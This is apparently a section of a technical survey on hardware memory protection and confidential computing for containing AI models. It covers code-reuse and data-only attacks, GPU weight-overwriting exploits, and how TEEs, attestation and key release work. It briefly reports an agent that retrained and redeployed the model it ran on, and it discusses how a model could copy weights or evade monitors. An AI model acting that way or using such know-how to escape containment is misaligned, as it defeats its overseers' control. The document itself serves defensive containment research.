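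Programs cannot forge capabilities. A hidden bit marks each one as genuine, and the processor clears that bit if a program overwrites any part of the capability with ordinary data. A program can derive a narrower capability from one it already has, but never a wider one.

Suppose a loader has a capability to read and write 140 GB of memory. It copies in the weights, derives a second capability with the same limits but permission only to read, passes that to the inference code and deletes the first. The inference code cannot write to the weights through that capability, however badly a bug corrupts the program's data. Other software could still change the weights if it has a capability to write to the same memory. At start-up, the processor gives the first program access to everything, and the operating system normally keeps broad capabilities for its own use, so the kernel stays in the trusted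 computing base unless its designers split it up.

Moving existing systems to CHERI requires major changes. Pointers on a 64-bit machine double in size to 128 bits. Developers have to recompile their software and rewrite the parts that treat pointers as plain numbers, and owners have to buy new processors. Arm built a research processor called Morello, and a few companies have worked on CHERI for small embedded chips, but the phones, PCs and AI servers in general use in 2026 do not have it. CHERI also leaves side channels open. ElAtali (2025), in *Hardware-Assisted Defenses for Data Integrity and Confidentiality*, extended a CHERI research processor to close some of them.

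### New behaviour from existing code

W^X and the locks on kernel code control which instructions a machine can run, but not the order in which it runs them. Before 2007, security researchers knew that an attacker could misuse the functions already in a program's libraries, but they considered this much weaker than running new code. They thought the attacker could only call one whole function after another, and that the library's maintainers could remove the dangerous ones.

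Shacham (2007), in *The Geometry of Innocent Flesh on the Bone*, showed that both assumptions were wrong. In one Linux version of the standard C library, which nearly every Unix program loads, he found thousands of usable instruction sequences, often only two or three instructions long. A small selection was enough to express any computation. Removing functions from the library does not help, because the technique doesn't call any. The compiler produced many of the sequences by accident. Instructions on Intel's processors vary in length and follow each other without gaps, so starting one byte later can give different instructions, much as "address" contains "dress".

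Shacham called the technique return-oriented programming. It needs a bug that lets the attacker corrupt the program's data, and W^X doesn't prevent such bugs. Roemer, Buchanan and colleagues extended the result beyond Intel's processors in *Return-Oriented Programming*. Code reuse also works on GPUs.

Shacham's finding resembles the theorem by Qiu and colleagues about prompts, because in both cases a fixed set of instructions can carry out any program if given the right data. Researchers have also tested a stricter separation of code from data than page permissions, on two machines with physically separate instruction memory, and got past it on both.

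The Sequoia AVC Advantage is a voting machine from the early 1980s that some American states still used in 2009. Its software was stored in read-only chips, which the hardware prevented anything from overwriting, and a special circuit stopped the processor from fetching instructions from working memory. A desktop operating system can reclassify a page of memory on request, but no software on this machine could. In *Can DREs Provide Long-Lasting Security?*, Checkoway, Feldman and colleagues still made it carry out arbitrary computations using 16 KB of its own software, and they demonstrated on a real machine that they could move votes from one candidate to another. They needed a bug in the software and brief physical access to the machine, but no source code or internal documents. The work took less than 16 person-months, and they estimated that repeating it would cost about $100,000.

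The software in the read-only chips never changed, and a restart from those chips restored the original behaviour, as Checkoway explains in UC San Diego's *Computer Scientists Take Over Electronic Voting Machine with New Programming Technique* (2009). But the machine's power switch only sent a signal to the software instead of cutting the power, so switching it off did not guarantee a restart. UC San Diego adds that machines then in service might have had this particular bug corrected, although they had the same architecture.

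In *Code Injection Attacks on Harvard-Architecture Devices*, Francillon and Castelluccia (2008) sent code of their choice by radio to a Micaz, a small wireless sensor with an Atmel microcontroller, and used a software bug to place it in program memory. The code was still there after a reset. Many specialists had thought code injection was impossible on this design because the processor can fetch instructions only from program memory, and ordinary instructions can write only to data memory. The attack also had to work within 4 KB of working memory and at most 28 bytes of content per radio packet. Francillon and Castelluccia also proposed countermeasures.

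Many Harvard microcontrollers allow writes to program memory so that their software can be updated, and the attackers got past the barrier through this exception. On the Atmel chip, the instruction that writes to program memory works only within the bootloader, the small program that installs updates. The attackers used code reuse to run the bootloader's own instructions and write their code into program memory. Checking signatures on official updates would not have helped, because the injected code did not arrive as an official update.

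A proper restart repaired the voting machine because it had no instruction for rewriting its program, whereas the sensor had one and the damage was permanent. A model's weights could also be permanently altered if software on the running server can install a new file. An operator who keeps the installer on a different machine, or makes it depend on a physical switch, loses some convenience but can repair the server with a proper restart, as with the voting machine.

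### Control-flow integrity and data-only attacks

The standard defense against code reuse is control-flow integrity. A program normally follows a limited number of paths through its instructions, which a compiler can work out in advance. Control-flow integrity checks each jump as the program runs and stops the program if the jump leaves those paths.

Recent Intel and AMD chips can keep a second copy of the addresses that functions return to, in memory that ordinary writes cannot change, and compare the two copies at each return. Apple's chips have signed such addresses since 2018. The processor computes a short signature with a secret key, stores it in the unused upper bits of the address and checks it before using the address. A mismatch ends the program. Signing slows programs only slightly, but developers have to build their software for it, and coverage varies. Apple uses it in its system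 software and built-in apps. The kernel sets up both protections, so an attacker who controls the kernel may be able to turn them off.

Even perfect control-flow integrity leaves the program's other data unprotected. In one case, an attacker gained full administrative rights on a file server by changing one stored number, the identity of the current user, while the program followed its normal path. In *Data-Oriented Programming* (2016), Hu, Shinde and colleagues searched nine real programs for operations that an attacker could drive by corrupting data alone, and found 7,518. Eight of the programs had the building blocks for arbitrary computation, and the researchers confirmed that a complete attack of this kind was possible in two of them. They also built three working attacks, all with W^X switched on. One changed the permissions on read-only pages, which a lock on a model's weights has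 to prevent.

A later survey, *Exploitation Techniques for Data-Oriented Attacks*, concluded that defenders had not dealt adequately with the threat, and a 2026 case suggests that this is still true of very recent hardware. Apple's own attack team worked on Memory Integrity Enforcement from 2020 to 2025 and could not rebuild any of the exploits it took from real iPhone attacks to get past the new protection. But in May 2026 the security company Calif announced a data-only attack on the macOS kernel that worked on an M5 Mac with the protection on. The attack gave an ordinary user account full administrative rights. Calif found the two bugs on 25 April and had a working exploit on 1 May. *Apple MIE Exploitation Challenge* (Blazakis, Dang and Maine, 2026) reports that Apple fixed the bugs in macOS 26.6.

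Apple's team had found and closed off whole lines of attack during development, but its failure to rebuild the old exploits could not show that no other attack remained, which was Anderson's complaint about tiger teams. Calif's result also matters for AI containment because Anthropic's model Mythos Preview helped find the bugs and develop the exploit. Calif says human experts were needed to get past the new protection itself. Still, anyone who relies on a kernel to contain a model should assume that the model may be good at finding kernel bugs.

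Many data-only attacks begin with a write outside an object's bounds, and the capabilities in a CHERI processor block that write whether it targets an address or a user's identity number. Kernels with a mathematical proof of correctness go further and rule out whole classes of bugs. Neither helps when a program misuses access that it legitimately has. For example, a misleading request can cause a tool to delete the wrong file in a folder where it is allowed to delete files, using only valid pointers and legal jumps.

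Hu and colleagues noted that web browsers are especially exposed to data-only attacks because they contain interpreters, which do whatever the incoming data specifies. Inference code is also an interpreter, and a prompt can redirect it without exploiting a memory bug. The mechanisms in this table therefore protect the software around a model much better than they control the model itself.

| Mechanism | What it guarantees | What it does not |
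|---|---|---|
| W^X | The processor does not run instructions from pages that are currently writable | Existing code can still run in a harmful order, and the kernel can change the permissions |
| Separate instruction memory | The processor cannot run instructions from data memory | Code reuse still works, and an update instruction may allow permanent changes |
| Locked kernel code (Apple) | No software can alter the kernel's code until a restart | Kernel data stays writable |
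| Page-table monitor (Apple) | The kernel cannot freely edit page tables | Data that the kernel may legitimately change stays exposed, as do bugs in the monitor |
| Hypervisor-checked code (Windows) | Only signed code can run in the kernel | Signed code may have bugs, and an administrator can usually switch the check off |
| Memory tagging | Writes that spill into a neighbouring tagged piece of memory fail | Errors within one piece go unnoticed, and an attacker may guess or learn a tag |
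| CHERI | A program cannot exceed the limits and permissions of the capabilities it has | A program can misuse access it legitimately has, and side channels remain |
| Control-flow integrity | Jumps stay on paths that the check allows | Corrupted data can cause harm along those paths |

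## Do AI accelerators enforce the same separation?

The locks described so far act on a central processor (CPU), but the working copy of a large model's weights is usually in GPU memory. NVIDIA makes most of the GPUs that run large models, and much of the published research on GPU memory protection is about its hardware. NVIDIA GPUs have their own MMU and page tables, which include a read-only bit. On the GPUs where researchers have checked this bit, the driver did not set it, so the hardware did not stop a GPU program from overwriting the weights it was reading.

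### How an NVIDIA GPU isolates memory

The inference program requests GPU memory from the GPU driver, part of which runs in the operating-system kernel, and then copies the weights into that memory. Developers usually write GPU programs in CUDA, NVIDIA's extension of C++. Like C++, CUDA doesn't check that a program stays within the memory meant for it.

According to *GPUBreach* (2026), a study of attacks on GPU memory, each process that uses the GPU has its own address space and page tables on it. The GPU's memory management unit (MMU) translates every address through the tables of the process whose program is running, so a program has no address for another process's data and normally can't read or change it. However, the tables are stored in GPU memory, where a Rowhammer attack could alter them.

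The driver shares its work with NVIDIA firmware that runs on a small management processor on the GPU. The NVIDIA engineer Skeggs wrote Linux support code, in *drm/nouveau*, that includes the start-up sequence for this firmware on two recent GPU generations, Hopper and Blackwell. The driver and the firmware both belong to the trusted computing base, because a fault in either could undo the separation between processes.

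NVIDIA's *gp100 mmu format*, which documents the page tables of the 2016 Pascal generation of GPUs, lists the permissions for each memory page. One bit blocks unprivileged requests to the page, and another causes a fault on any write. A third blocks atomic operations, which read and change a value in one uninterruptible step.

Suppose that a GPU program tries to write to a page of weights.

1. One of the program's threads reaches an instruction to store a value at an address among the weights.
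2. The GPU's MMU translates the address, using a recent translation or the page table.
3. The table entry is valid, and its read-only bit is zero.
4. The write succeeds, and later requests use the altered weight.

If the driver had set the read-only bit on the weights, the MMU would raise a fault at step 3. The same program has good reason to write to the KV cache, which is in the same address space. Because the bit is unset on both, the MMU allows writes to the weights as well as the cache.

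### Ways of sharing one GPU

Cloud companies often run several customers' work on one GPU. NVIDIA offers four main ways to do this.

| Way of sharing | How it divides the GPU | What it separates | What users still share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-slicing | Processes take turns on the whole GPU | Address spaces | Memory capacity, caches and memory channels |
| Multi-Process Service | GPU programs from several processes run at once | Address spaces, since the Volta generation of 2017 | Caches and memory channels, and a serious fault in one process can end the others |
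| Multi-Instance GPU | Up to seven instances, each with its own processing units | Address spaces, sections of memory and parts of the main cache | The link to the CPU and some address-translation hardware |
| Virtual GPU | A hypervisor gives each virtual machine a share | Virtual machines, each with a fixed amount of memory | Processing units, which the machines use in turn unless the operator also uses Multi-Instance GPU |

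Multi-Instance GPU gives the strongest hardware separation, while time-slicing is the most flexible. All four protect users from one another, but none protects a model from the GPU programs of its own inference process, which share an address space with the weights. GPU confidential computing has a different purpose, which is to hide data from the machine's owner.

### Executable data and writable code

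Studies of older NVIDIA GPUs had concluded that an attacker could not run injected code on them, because code and data were separate or data pages were not executable. *GPU Memory Exploitation for Fun and Profit* (Guo, Zhang and Yang, 2024) found the opposite on newer ones, which had no W^X. They ran instructions from data pages and let GPU programs overwrite code pages.

The page-table format had no execute bit, so the driver could not mark data pages as non-executable. The format had a read-only bit, but the driver left it unset even on code pages. When the researchers set this bit on a page, the GPU blocked all writes to that page. This is the most useful finding for containment because the hardware could already protect weights from being overwritten, but the driver did not use this protection.

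Guo and colleagues confirmed that the protection was missing on five GPUs: the Tesla V100 and A100, which are data-centre models, and the RTX 2070, RTX 3080 and RTX 4090. The results were the same with drivers from July 2021 to March 2024.

To measure the effect on a model, the researchers ran four image classifiers on an A100, inside a virtual machine with a virtual GPU. The attacker was a remote user who could only send requests to the service. The researchers changed weights in the first layer of each classifier in two ways. With injected code, they could set the new values, and they chose large ones. Code reuse let them choose which weights to change but not the new values.

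| Classifier | Original accuracy | Injected code, 10% of first-layer weights changed | Injected code, all changed | Code reuse, 10% changed | Code reuse, all changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 87.4% | 10.0% | 10.0% | 87.1% | 10.8% |
| VGG-19 | 83.6% | 13.5% | 9.7% | 74.9% | 10.0% |
| ResNet-50 | 85.0% | 58.2% | 44.4% | 84.9% | 65.3% |
| Vision Transformer | 93.6% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 92.8% | 88.5% |

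The first two classifiers choose among 10 categories and the other two among 1,000, so random guessing would score 10% and 0.1% respectively. Code reuse did less damage because the values it wrote happened to be small and close to the originals. These figures measure lost accuracy, not how easily an attacker could give a model a particular new behaviour.

The attack needed a memory bug in the inference software, and the researchers planted one. They found no exploitable bug in the standard machine-learning frameworks, though they thought some probably exist. They cite an earlier study that found 13 buffer overflows (reads or writes past the end of a block of memory) in seven of the 175 GPU programs it examined. NVIDIA learned of the findings in October 2023, acknowledged them and asked to be told when they became public.

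Inference services keep the weights in GPU memory between requests to save time. One malicious request that altered them could therefore spoil every later user's answers until the operator reloaded the weights from disk.

An outsider needs to exploit a bug to reach the weights, but a GPU program running in the inference process can already write to them. If a coding model writes a faster GPU program and an operator installs it in the service, that program has write access from the start.

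### Code reuse with W^X in place

Current GPUs lack W^X, according to earlier work cited in *CUDA, Woulda, Shoulda* (Roels, Jacobs and Volckaert, 2025). If NVIDIA added it, injected code would stop working, as it did on CPUs. The paper examines which attacks would still work, and its experiments assume a future GPU with W^X.

Guo and colleagues found 52 usable instruction sequences in the NVIDIA library code that every CUDA program loads, too few for arbitrary computation. Roels and colleagues found 278 in a newer version and showed that these were enough. They did this on a Quadro T400, a small workstation GPU, again starting from a memory bug in the GPU program. As Shacham found on CPUs, W^X does not block such an attack. Roels and colleagues report no reply from NVIDIA.

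The two teams disagree about which weaker protections NVIDIA provides. One is the stack canary, a secret value placed next to a function's return address so that an overflow that reaches the address also damages the secret. Guo and colleagues wrote that NVIDIA had not adopted it. Roels and colleagues found that NVIDIA's compiler offered it as an option but left some vulnerable functions without a canary. The other is address randomisation, which puts code and data at unpredictable places in memory. Guo and colleagues reported that the library stayed at a fixed address, but Roels and colleagues found that its address changed. The teams used different software versions, which may explain some of the disagreement. Both concluded that neither protection would stop a determined attacker.

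A code-reuse attack still cannot write to a page whose read-only bit is set, because the MMU checks writes from existing instructions like any others. Read-only weights would survive such an attack as long as the attacker could not also change the page tables.

### GPU access to the CPU's memory

Traditionally, a GPU program could use only GPU memory, and the process on the CPU copied data in and out. This was slow to program, so NVIDIA introduced unified memory, which both processors can use through the same addresses. At first, developers had to request this memory explicitly, and the GPU could not access the rest of the process's memory.

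A newer Linux feature, Heterogeneous Memory Management (HMM), removes that step. If a GPU program uses an address that is not in GPU memory, the driver moves the page there from main memory. NVIDIA's open-source driver has enabled HMM by default since version 535, where the Linux kernel and CUDA versions support it, so it also affects applications whose developers never meant to use it.

Roh, Choi and colleagues (2026) found in *GHost in the Shell* that HMM gives a GPU program the same access to the CPU process's memory as the process itself has. On an RTX 4060, they used a compromised GPU program to read and change that memory, and then took control of the process. They demonstrated this on the machine-learning framework PyTorch, after planting a bug in it, and on Chrome's GPU process. Chrome does not yet run such GPU programs from websites, so they inserted their own. They reported the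 problem to NVIDIA in June 2025, and their disclosure statement mentions no reply.

A monitor used for containment should therefore run in a separate process from the model's inference code, so that it has its own page table, which the GPU program does not share. An attacker who controls the inference process could still attack the kernel, and Roh and colleagues consider the GPU driver a likely route.

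Their proposed fix, SHELL, restores the boundary. A modified compiler identifies the data that the process passes to the GPU and puts it on separate pages, and a modified driver refuses to move any other page. In a test with a climate-data application, SHELL added about 1% to the running time. It does not stop an attacker from taking over the GPU program or changing the weights in GPU memory, but it keeps the damage from reaching the rest of the CPU process. Operators who don't need HMM can go back to requesting shared memory explicitly.

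### Finding memory bugs and blocking their effects

All these attacks begin with a memory bug or a hostile GPU program. Several projects from 2026 try to catch the bugs or limit what an attacker can do with them.

*Towards Standardized Evaluation of GPU Memory Safety with GMSBench* (Singh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes 149 small CUDA programs, each with one deliberate memory error. In 134 of them, the error had a visible effect when the program ran normally. In some, a write past the end of one block of memory landed in another valid block without causing a fault. Memcheck, the main memory-error detector in NVIDIA's Compute Sanitizer, caught 18 of the 144 errors it was tested on. Other tools in the same package did better on the narrower sets of errors they are meant to detect.

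The test programs were chosen to cover many unusual kinds of error, so memcheck may well catch more than an eighth of the bugs in real software. But when memcheck reports no errors, that is still only weak evidence that a GPU program is safe. *Hunting CUDA Bugs at Scale with cuFuzz* (Ibn Ziad and Kozyrakis, 2026) describes a complementary tool from NVIDIA that searches for bugs by running CUDA programs on large numbers of generated inputs.

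CuSafe adds memory checks to programs for today's NVIDIA GPUs. It stores the limits of each block of memory next to the block, and marks pointers so that it can compare them with those limits. In *CuSafe*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report that the tool had the best coverage of any GPU checker on 33 security tests. Across 44 programs, including two Llama language models, it slowed execution by 13% on average and used 0.3% more memory. These overheads are small enough for some services to leave the checks on, though a company that runs thousands of GPUs would notice them.

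GPUArmor, developed by NVIDIA researchers, does part of the work of checking memory accesses in hardware. It keeps a table with the start and size of every block of memory and checks each access against it. Ibn Ziad, Damani and colleagues (2026) report in *GPUArmor* an average slowdown of 8%, compared with nearly 36% for an earlier software checker. A variant that works without recompiling programs slows them by 2.2%. The design relies on new GPU instructions (*GPUArmor*, 2025 version), so operators cannot install it on GPUs they already own.

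Memory checks of this kind would stop an out-of-bounds write to the KV cache from reaching the weights but, like CHERI, would not stop a GPU program from misusing a valid pointer to the weights.

WarpGuard applies control-flow integrity to compiled GPU programs and does not try to prevent the bad write itself. *WARPGUARD* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) reports a test on 77 compiled CUDA files containing 51,621 control-flow instructions. Corrupted data does not normally change where most of these instructions lead. The exceptions included 1,343 function returns, as well as jumps whose destination the program looks up as it runs. WarpGuard worked out the allowed destinations for 154 groups of such jumps and failed for 15.

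Only 31 of the 77 files contained instructions that WarpGuard could protect. The other files aren't necessarily vulnerable, because many GPU programs have no returns after the compiler merges small functions into larger ones. WarpGuard stopped every test attack that reached a protected instruction. It still allowed a jump to be switched from one legitimate destination to another, which was possible in 45 of the groups. Santos-Grueiro also searched third-party software for returns that an attacker could redirect in practice and confirmed none.

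The version with the broadest coverage made programs take about nine to ten times as long to run, which is too slow for a commercial service. The general-purpose tool that inserts the checks accounted for most of that time, rather than the checks. A second version avoids this overhead by patching the compiled code in advance, but it accepted only 17 of 59 real files and works on only one generation of GPU.

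WarpGuard also depends on nobody altering the protected code. Code pages were writable on the GPUs that Guo and colleagues tested, so an attacker who could write to them could remove the checks. Control-flow integrity on a GPU therefore requires read-only code pages.

### Hopper, Blackwell and other makers' accelerators

The newest GPU that Guo and colleagues tested is from the 2022 Ada Lovelace generation. Many AI data centres now use Hopper and Blackwell GPUs, which have a different page-table format. A Linux patch titled *Add MMU v3 page table types* (2026) describes the format for "Hopper and later GPUs". A single field replaces the separate settings for privilege, read-only access, atomic operations and caching, so pages can still be made read-only. The patch's list of main changes from the older format does not include an execute permission.

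A format shows only what the driver could enforce, so it doesn't establish whether code pages on Hopper are writable, as they were on an A100, or whether NVIDIA has fixed the problem. Repeating the test by Guo and colleagues on these GPUs, with current drivers, would settle the question.

The evidence about memory bugs is better. Singh and colleagues ran their test programs on an RTX A5000, an A100 and a GH200, which contains a Hopper GPU, and got identical results on all three, so stray writes from one block of GPU memory into another still take effect on Hopper. Santos-Grueiro ran a smaller set of attack tests on a Hopper H100, where WarpGuard behaved as it had on older GPUs. The project page for *CuSafe* shows the tool catching an out-of-bounds access on an RTX 5090, a Blackwell GPU. None of these tests checked whether the hardware would block a write to a code page.

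Unlike NVIDIA's page tables, AMD's have separate read, write and execute bits, which are defined in its open-source Linux driver, so an AMD GPU can in principle enforce W^X. As with NVIDIA's read-only bit, the benefit depends on whether the software sets these bits strictly for code and weights. AMD has also announced support for HMM, but Roh and colleagues did not test AMD hardware, and they note that companies can implement HMM differently.

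Google's TPUs, chips designed for neural networks, differ from GPUs in design. The first TPU, which Google described in 2017, received its instructions from the CPU and read its weights from a dedicated memory whose contents did not change during inference. In later TPUs, each core fetches its instructions from a separate instruction memory, much like a Harvard machine. This layout makes it harder to run data as code, but it does not alone make the instruction memory or the weights read-only, because software fills the instruction memory and a large model's weights are in general-purpose memory beside other data.

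### What read-only weights would require

On the GPUs that Guo and colleagues tested, changing the driver would be enough to protect the weights from GPU programs. After the inference program had copied the weights into GPU memory, the driver would set the read-only bit on the pages that hold them. According to *GPUBreach*, the driver uses 2-megabyte pages for ordinary GPU memory, so the 140 GB of weights in the earlier example would need about 67,000 table entries, spread over several GPUs. As with W^X on a CPU, this protection should add almost no run-time overhead.

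Inference software would have to keep the weights and the KV cache on separate pages, because the bit applies to a whole page. Frameworks that take one large piece of GPU memory and divide it among many uses would need some rewriting.

The driver could lock code pages in the same way. CUDA programs may arrive in a portable form that NVIDIA's software translates into machine code for the particular GPU, and the driver would then have to wait for the translation to finish before locking the pages. Operators could no longer replace GPU programs while the service runs.

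The driver would also need a rule, like the Linux sealing feature, that prevents the inference process from having the read-only bit cleared. The rule would have to cover copies that the CPU requests, because the inference process normally fills GPU memory that way and could otherwise overwrite the weights. Even then, whoever controls the kernel, the driver or the management firmware could remove this protection. Preventing that would require a hardware lock that lasts until the GPU resets, similar to the one Apple uses for its kernel.

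Stopping the GPU from running data as code is harder, because NVIDIA would have to add an execute permission to the page-table format and to the chips that read it. For protecting the weights, this permission matters less than the read-only bit, because even injected code can't write to a read-only page. But injected code could still compute with other numbers instead of the weights, so a full guarantee about the model's behaviour needs both permissions and some form of control-flow integrity.

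Researchers could try making the weights read-only on existing hardware. Roh and colleagues built SHELL by modifying NVIDIA's open-source driver, and a prototype could start from the same code.

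## Does confidential computing contain a model or only protect it?

Most of the protections described so far fail if the kernel, hypervisor or driver is hostile. Confidential computing removes some of this software from the trusted computing base. It runs a program in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-isolated area whose contents the machine's owner and operating system cannot normally read or alter. Companies use it to process private data on rented machines, or to run a model on a customer's machine without revealing its weights.

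A TEE protects whatever is inside it from the host. Containment has to protect the host and the rest of the world from the model, which a TEE does not do by itself. A TEE can provide evidence of the code a machine loaded and keys that only approved code can obtain, and a containment system can use both.

### Encrypted memory and signed evidence

Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) describes a trusted execution environment (TEE) as a separation of roles in which the cloud provider runs the chip, the manufacturer secures it, and the customer controls the data. On an AI server, the TEE is usually a whole virtual machine, isolated by a processor feature such as Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP.

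The CPU encrypts the virtual machine's memory with a key that the hypervisor never has. A circuit in the memory controller encrypts data on its way to the memory chips and decrypts it on the way back, so programs inside the virtual machine run normally.

A customer needs more than encryption to know what is running in the virtual machine, so the hardware produces an attestation, a signed report on the software loaded at launch. The report contains measurements, short fingerprints that change if even one bit of the software changes. A chain of certificates links the signature to the chip's maker, so a customer can check the report remotely before sending any secrets.

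NVIDIA extended this scheme to GPUs with the Hopper generation. It has published few details, so Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, reconstructed much of the design by recording the traffic between an H100 and its driver and comparing it with NVIDIA's patents. The GPU's protection works only together with a confidential virtual machine on the CPU.

### From attestation to decrypted weights

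Suppose a company wants to run its model on someone else's machine. The order of events below follows NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow*, and the GPU's part comes from Gu and colleagues.

1. The company builds and signs an image of the virtual machine, which includes the inference code. It encrypts the weights and tells a key service which measurements to accept.
2. The machine's operator starts the virtual machine and a GPU in confidential mode. The GPU checks NVIDIA's signature on its firmware as it starts.
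3. A verifier sends a fresh random number. Software in the virtual machine collects signed evidence from the CPU and the GPU and ties it to that number, so nobody can reuse an old report.
4. The verifier compares the evidence with reference values. The GPU's report has 64 records, each with the fingerprint of some piece of firmware or configuration, and one mismatch is enough to fail the check.
5. The key service releases the key to the weights, encrypted so that only the virtual machine that passed the check can use it.
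6. The virtual machine decrypts the weights in its private memory. It encrypts them again with a key that it shares with the GPU and puts them in a buffer in ordinary memory.
7. The GPU fetches the weights from the buffer, checks that nobody has altered them, and decrypts them into a protected region of its own memory.

A user's prompt can then take the same route to the GPU. The user can check the attestation first, then encrypt the prompt so that only the TEE can read it. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) explains that where both the CPU and the GPU support it, a newer standard encrypts the link between them directly and makes the buffer unnecessary.

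### Which GPU memory is protected

The protected region holds the weights, the KV cache and the GPU programs. A firewall on the link to the CPU stops the host from reading or writing the region, and it also hides most of the GPU's control registers. Gu and colleagues tested how well it hides the registers with about 4.2 million reads. With confidential mode off, 7.94% of the reads returned a value other than zero or an error code. With it on, 1,042 did, or 0.02%. NVIDIA has not publicly documented most of these registers, and the researchers called on the company to explain why the ones that are still accessible need to be.

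*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes the weights, prompts and KV cache as protected the whole time, including on the links between GPUs. Inside GPU memory, though, access control protects them, not encryption. According to *CloakLM* (2026), both Hopper and Blackwell GPUs keep the weights unencrypted in that memory because encryption would slow every memory access too much. An attacker would have to open the chip package to read the memory cells directly, which Gu and colleagues consider difficult and likely to destroy the GPU.

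Data on its way to the GPU is more exposed. Gu and colleagues examined six kinds of traffic and found that most bulk data was encrypted but some of the information around it was not. For example, the driver encrypts the contents of its commands to the GPU's management processor but leaves their headers readable. A hostile host could use the headers to reorder, repeat or drop commands, which would partly undermine the integrity of the computation. The time a large transfer takes also reveals something about its size. The researchers could not assess CUDA's own traffic because that software is closed-source. They disclosed their findings to NVIDIA and recommended encrypting the headers too.

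Large models need several GPUs, and the switches that connect them add another gap in what a customer can verify. On Blackwell B300 servers, several customers can share the same switches, each with their own group of GPUs. *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) reports that a customer can verify the CPU's evidence and the GPUs' confidential mode, but cannot yet verify the software that manages the switches or the routes programmed into them.

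### Protection from the host, not from the model

NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* lists what this design does and does not cover. The table includes that list and adds two cases that matter for containment: a GPU program that overwrites the weights and an agent that sends data out.

| Attempt | Does confidential computing prevent it? |
|---|---|
| An administrator of the host reads the weights in memory | Yes |
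| A thief copies the model file from disk | The copy is useless without the key |
| The model's owner supplies a malicious virtual machine image | No |
| An attacker exploits a bug in the inference code | No |
| The application logs users' prompts | No |
| A GPU program in the inference process overwrites the weights | No |
| An agent in the virtual machine sends data over a connection it may use | No |
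| A corrupt administrator of the key service approves the wrong software | No |
| Someone uses a side channel or a physical attack | No |
| The operator cuts the power or blocks the network | No |

The GPU does place one limit on software inside the TEE. Once a GPU program has used the protected region, the hardware blocks it from all unprotected memory, and any attempted access causes a fault. This stops the program from leaking secrets to memory the host could read. The limit doesn't protect the weights from the program, because they are in the protected region too.

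Gu and colleagues therefore count the code-injection attack by Guo and colleagues among the threats that become critical if an attacker gets into the virtual machine. The virtual machine also has full privileges to configure the GPU, so an attacker who takes it over undermines the GPU's protection. An AI agent that runs commands in the same virtual machine as its own inference code would start inside this boundary.

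The last row of the table describes a weakness for a business that needs its service to stay up, but an advantage for containment. Although the host cannot read the model's memory, the host's operator can still switch the machine off, cut its network connection or refuse to start it.

Confidential computing can also hinder containment. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design guide from a security company and an AI developer, explains that a TEE disables debugging features to stop outsiders from monitoring or altering the program. A hypervisor meant to inspect a model's memory would be locked out along with the rest of the host. The operator would have to put the monitor inside the TEE, where a compromised virtual machine could interfere with it, or limit it to the prompts and outputs that pass through the network.

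### What keys and attestation add

Page permissions protect one copy of the weights in one machine's memory, while key release can control where any copy of the encrypted file will run. If an agent, or a person it has persuaded, copies that file to another server, the key service won't release the key until the server presents acceptable evidence. As NVIDIA describes it, a program gets the key by proving that it is the approved image on approved hardware.

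This would help against the kind of behaviour Irregular observed, where an agent retrained the model it ran on and deployed the result. An agent with only the encrypted file could not have retrained the model. But if the agent's tools can read the decrypted weights in memory, the agent can copy those instead, without sending a request to the key service.

The key service then becomes a target. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that an attacker who takes over the model owner's cloud account may be able to edit the service's policy and approve their own access. They suggest logging every use of the key and, for especially risky models, keeping the service offline except when someone needs to load the weights. Operators also have to withdraw approval from old software versions with known flaws, because those versions would otherwise pass attestation and receive the key.

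Attestation proves which code a machine loaded, but not that the code is safe. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design therefore lets all parties audit the source code of the program in the TEE. They also need to know that the running program was built from that source. One way to check this is a reproducible build, in which each party compiles the code separately and confirms that the results are identical.

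That program is a general-purpose loader that can run many different models, so verifying that a machine is running the approved loader does not prove that it is running the approved weights. For containment, the loader would also have to check a signature or fingerprint of the weights and reject any weights that fail the check.

The same design also limits how a model could communicate with the outside world. The program in the TEE can reach it only through one predefined channel to the host, and the guide recommends allowing access to as few services as possible. But the guide covers inference services, and an agent with a web browser and a command line would need a much wider channel.

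### Checked at launch, unguarded afterwards

If a faulty GPU program overwrites a layer of the model after a service has passed attestation, a new attestation report would normally show the same measurements as before. The CPU's evidence covers the virtual machine's image at launch, and the GPU's covers its firmware and settings. Neither normally covers the current contents of the weights. *PAL\*M* (2026), a proposal for attesting properties of large models, builds on the same two kinds of evidence, and in its threat model the GPU also attests its configuration.

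A model that updates its own weights as it runs creates the same problem even when there is no fault, because the attestation would still be accurate about the approved code.

NVIDIA already checks its own firmware at load time and locks it afterwards. Nertney and Mandakolathur state that the GPU runs only signed firmware and that hardware then prevents changes to it until the next reset. This resembles the kernel lock in Apple's chips. If NVIDIA offered a similar lock for a region of weights, and the attestation report recorded that it was on, a remote user could verify that the weights had not changed since loading.

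Until then, an operator can use attestation to show that a machine started with suitable protections. The approved image might include a driver that makes the weights read-only, a monitor, and a short list of permitted network connections. Attestation would prove that the machine loaded all of these, but the page permissions and network rules would still have to enforce the restrictions, and a bug in the virtual machine's kernel could defeat them.

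### How AI developers and policy researchers use it

Developers mainly want to prevent theft. *Securing AI Model Weights*, published in 2024 by the research organisation RAND, defines five security levels. The top two, SL4 and SL5, are for models whose theft would be especially dangerous, and are meant to withstand attackers ranging from leading state-sponsored groups to the most capable nations. According to a summary by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, RAND strongly recommends confidential computing at these levels, when it is available, with three conditions. The TEE must protect against physical attacks, the key to the weights must be generated and kept inside it, and the code that runs there must be specified in advance, audited and signed.

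The audit condition is the most useful of these for containment because it requires someone to check that the code uses the weights only as the AI workload needs. Pattern Labs and Anthropic add that a developer might keep the weights of such a model confidential from the start of training, so even its own staff could not access them directly. For SL5, RAND also recommends a team of experts who search for unknown vulnerabilities in everything that protects the weights.

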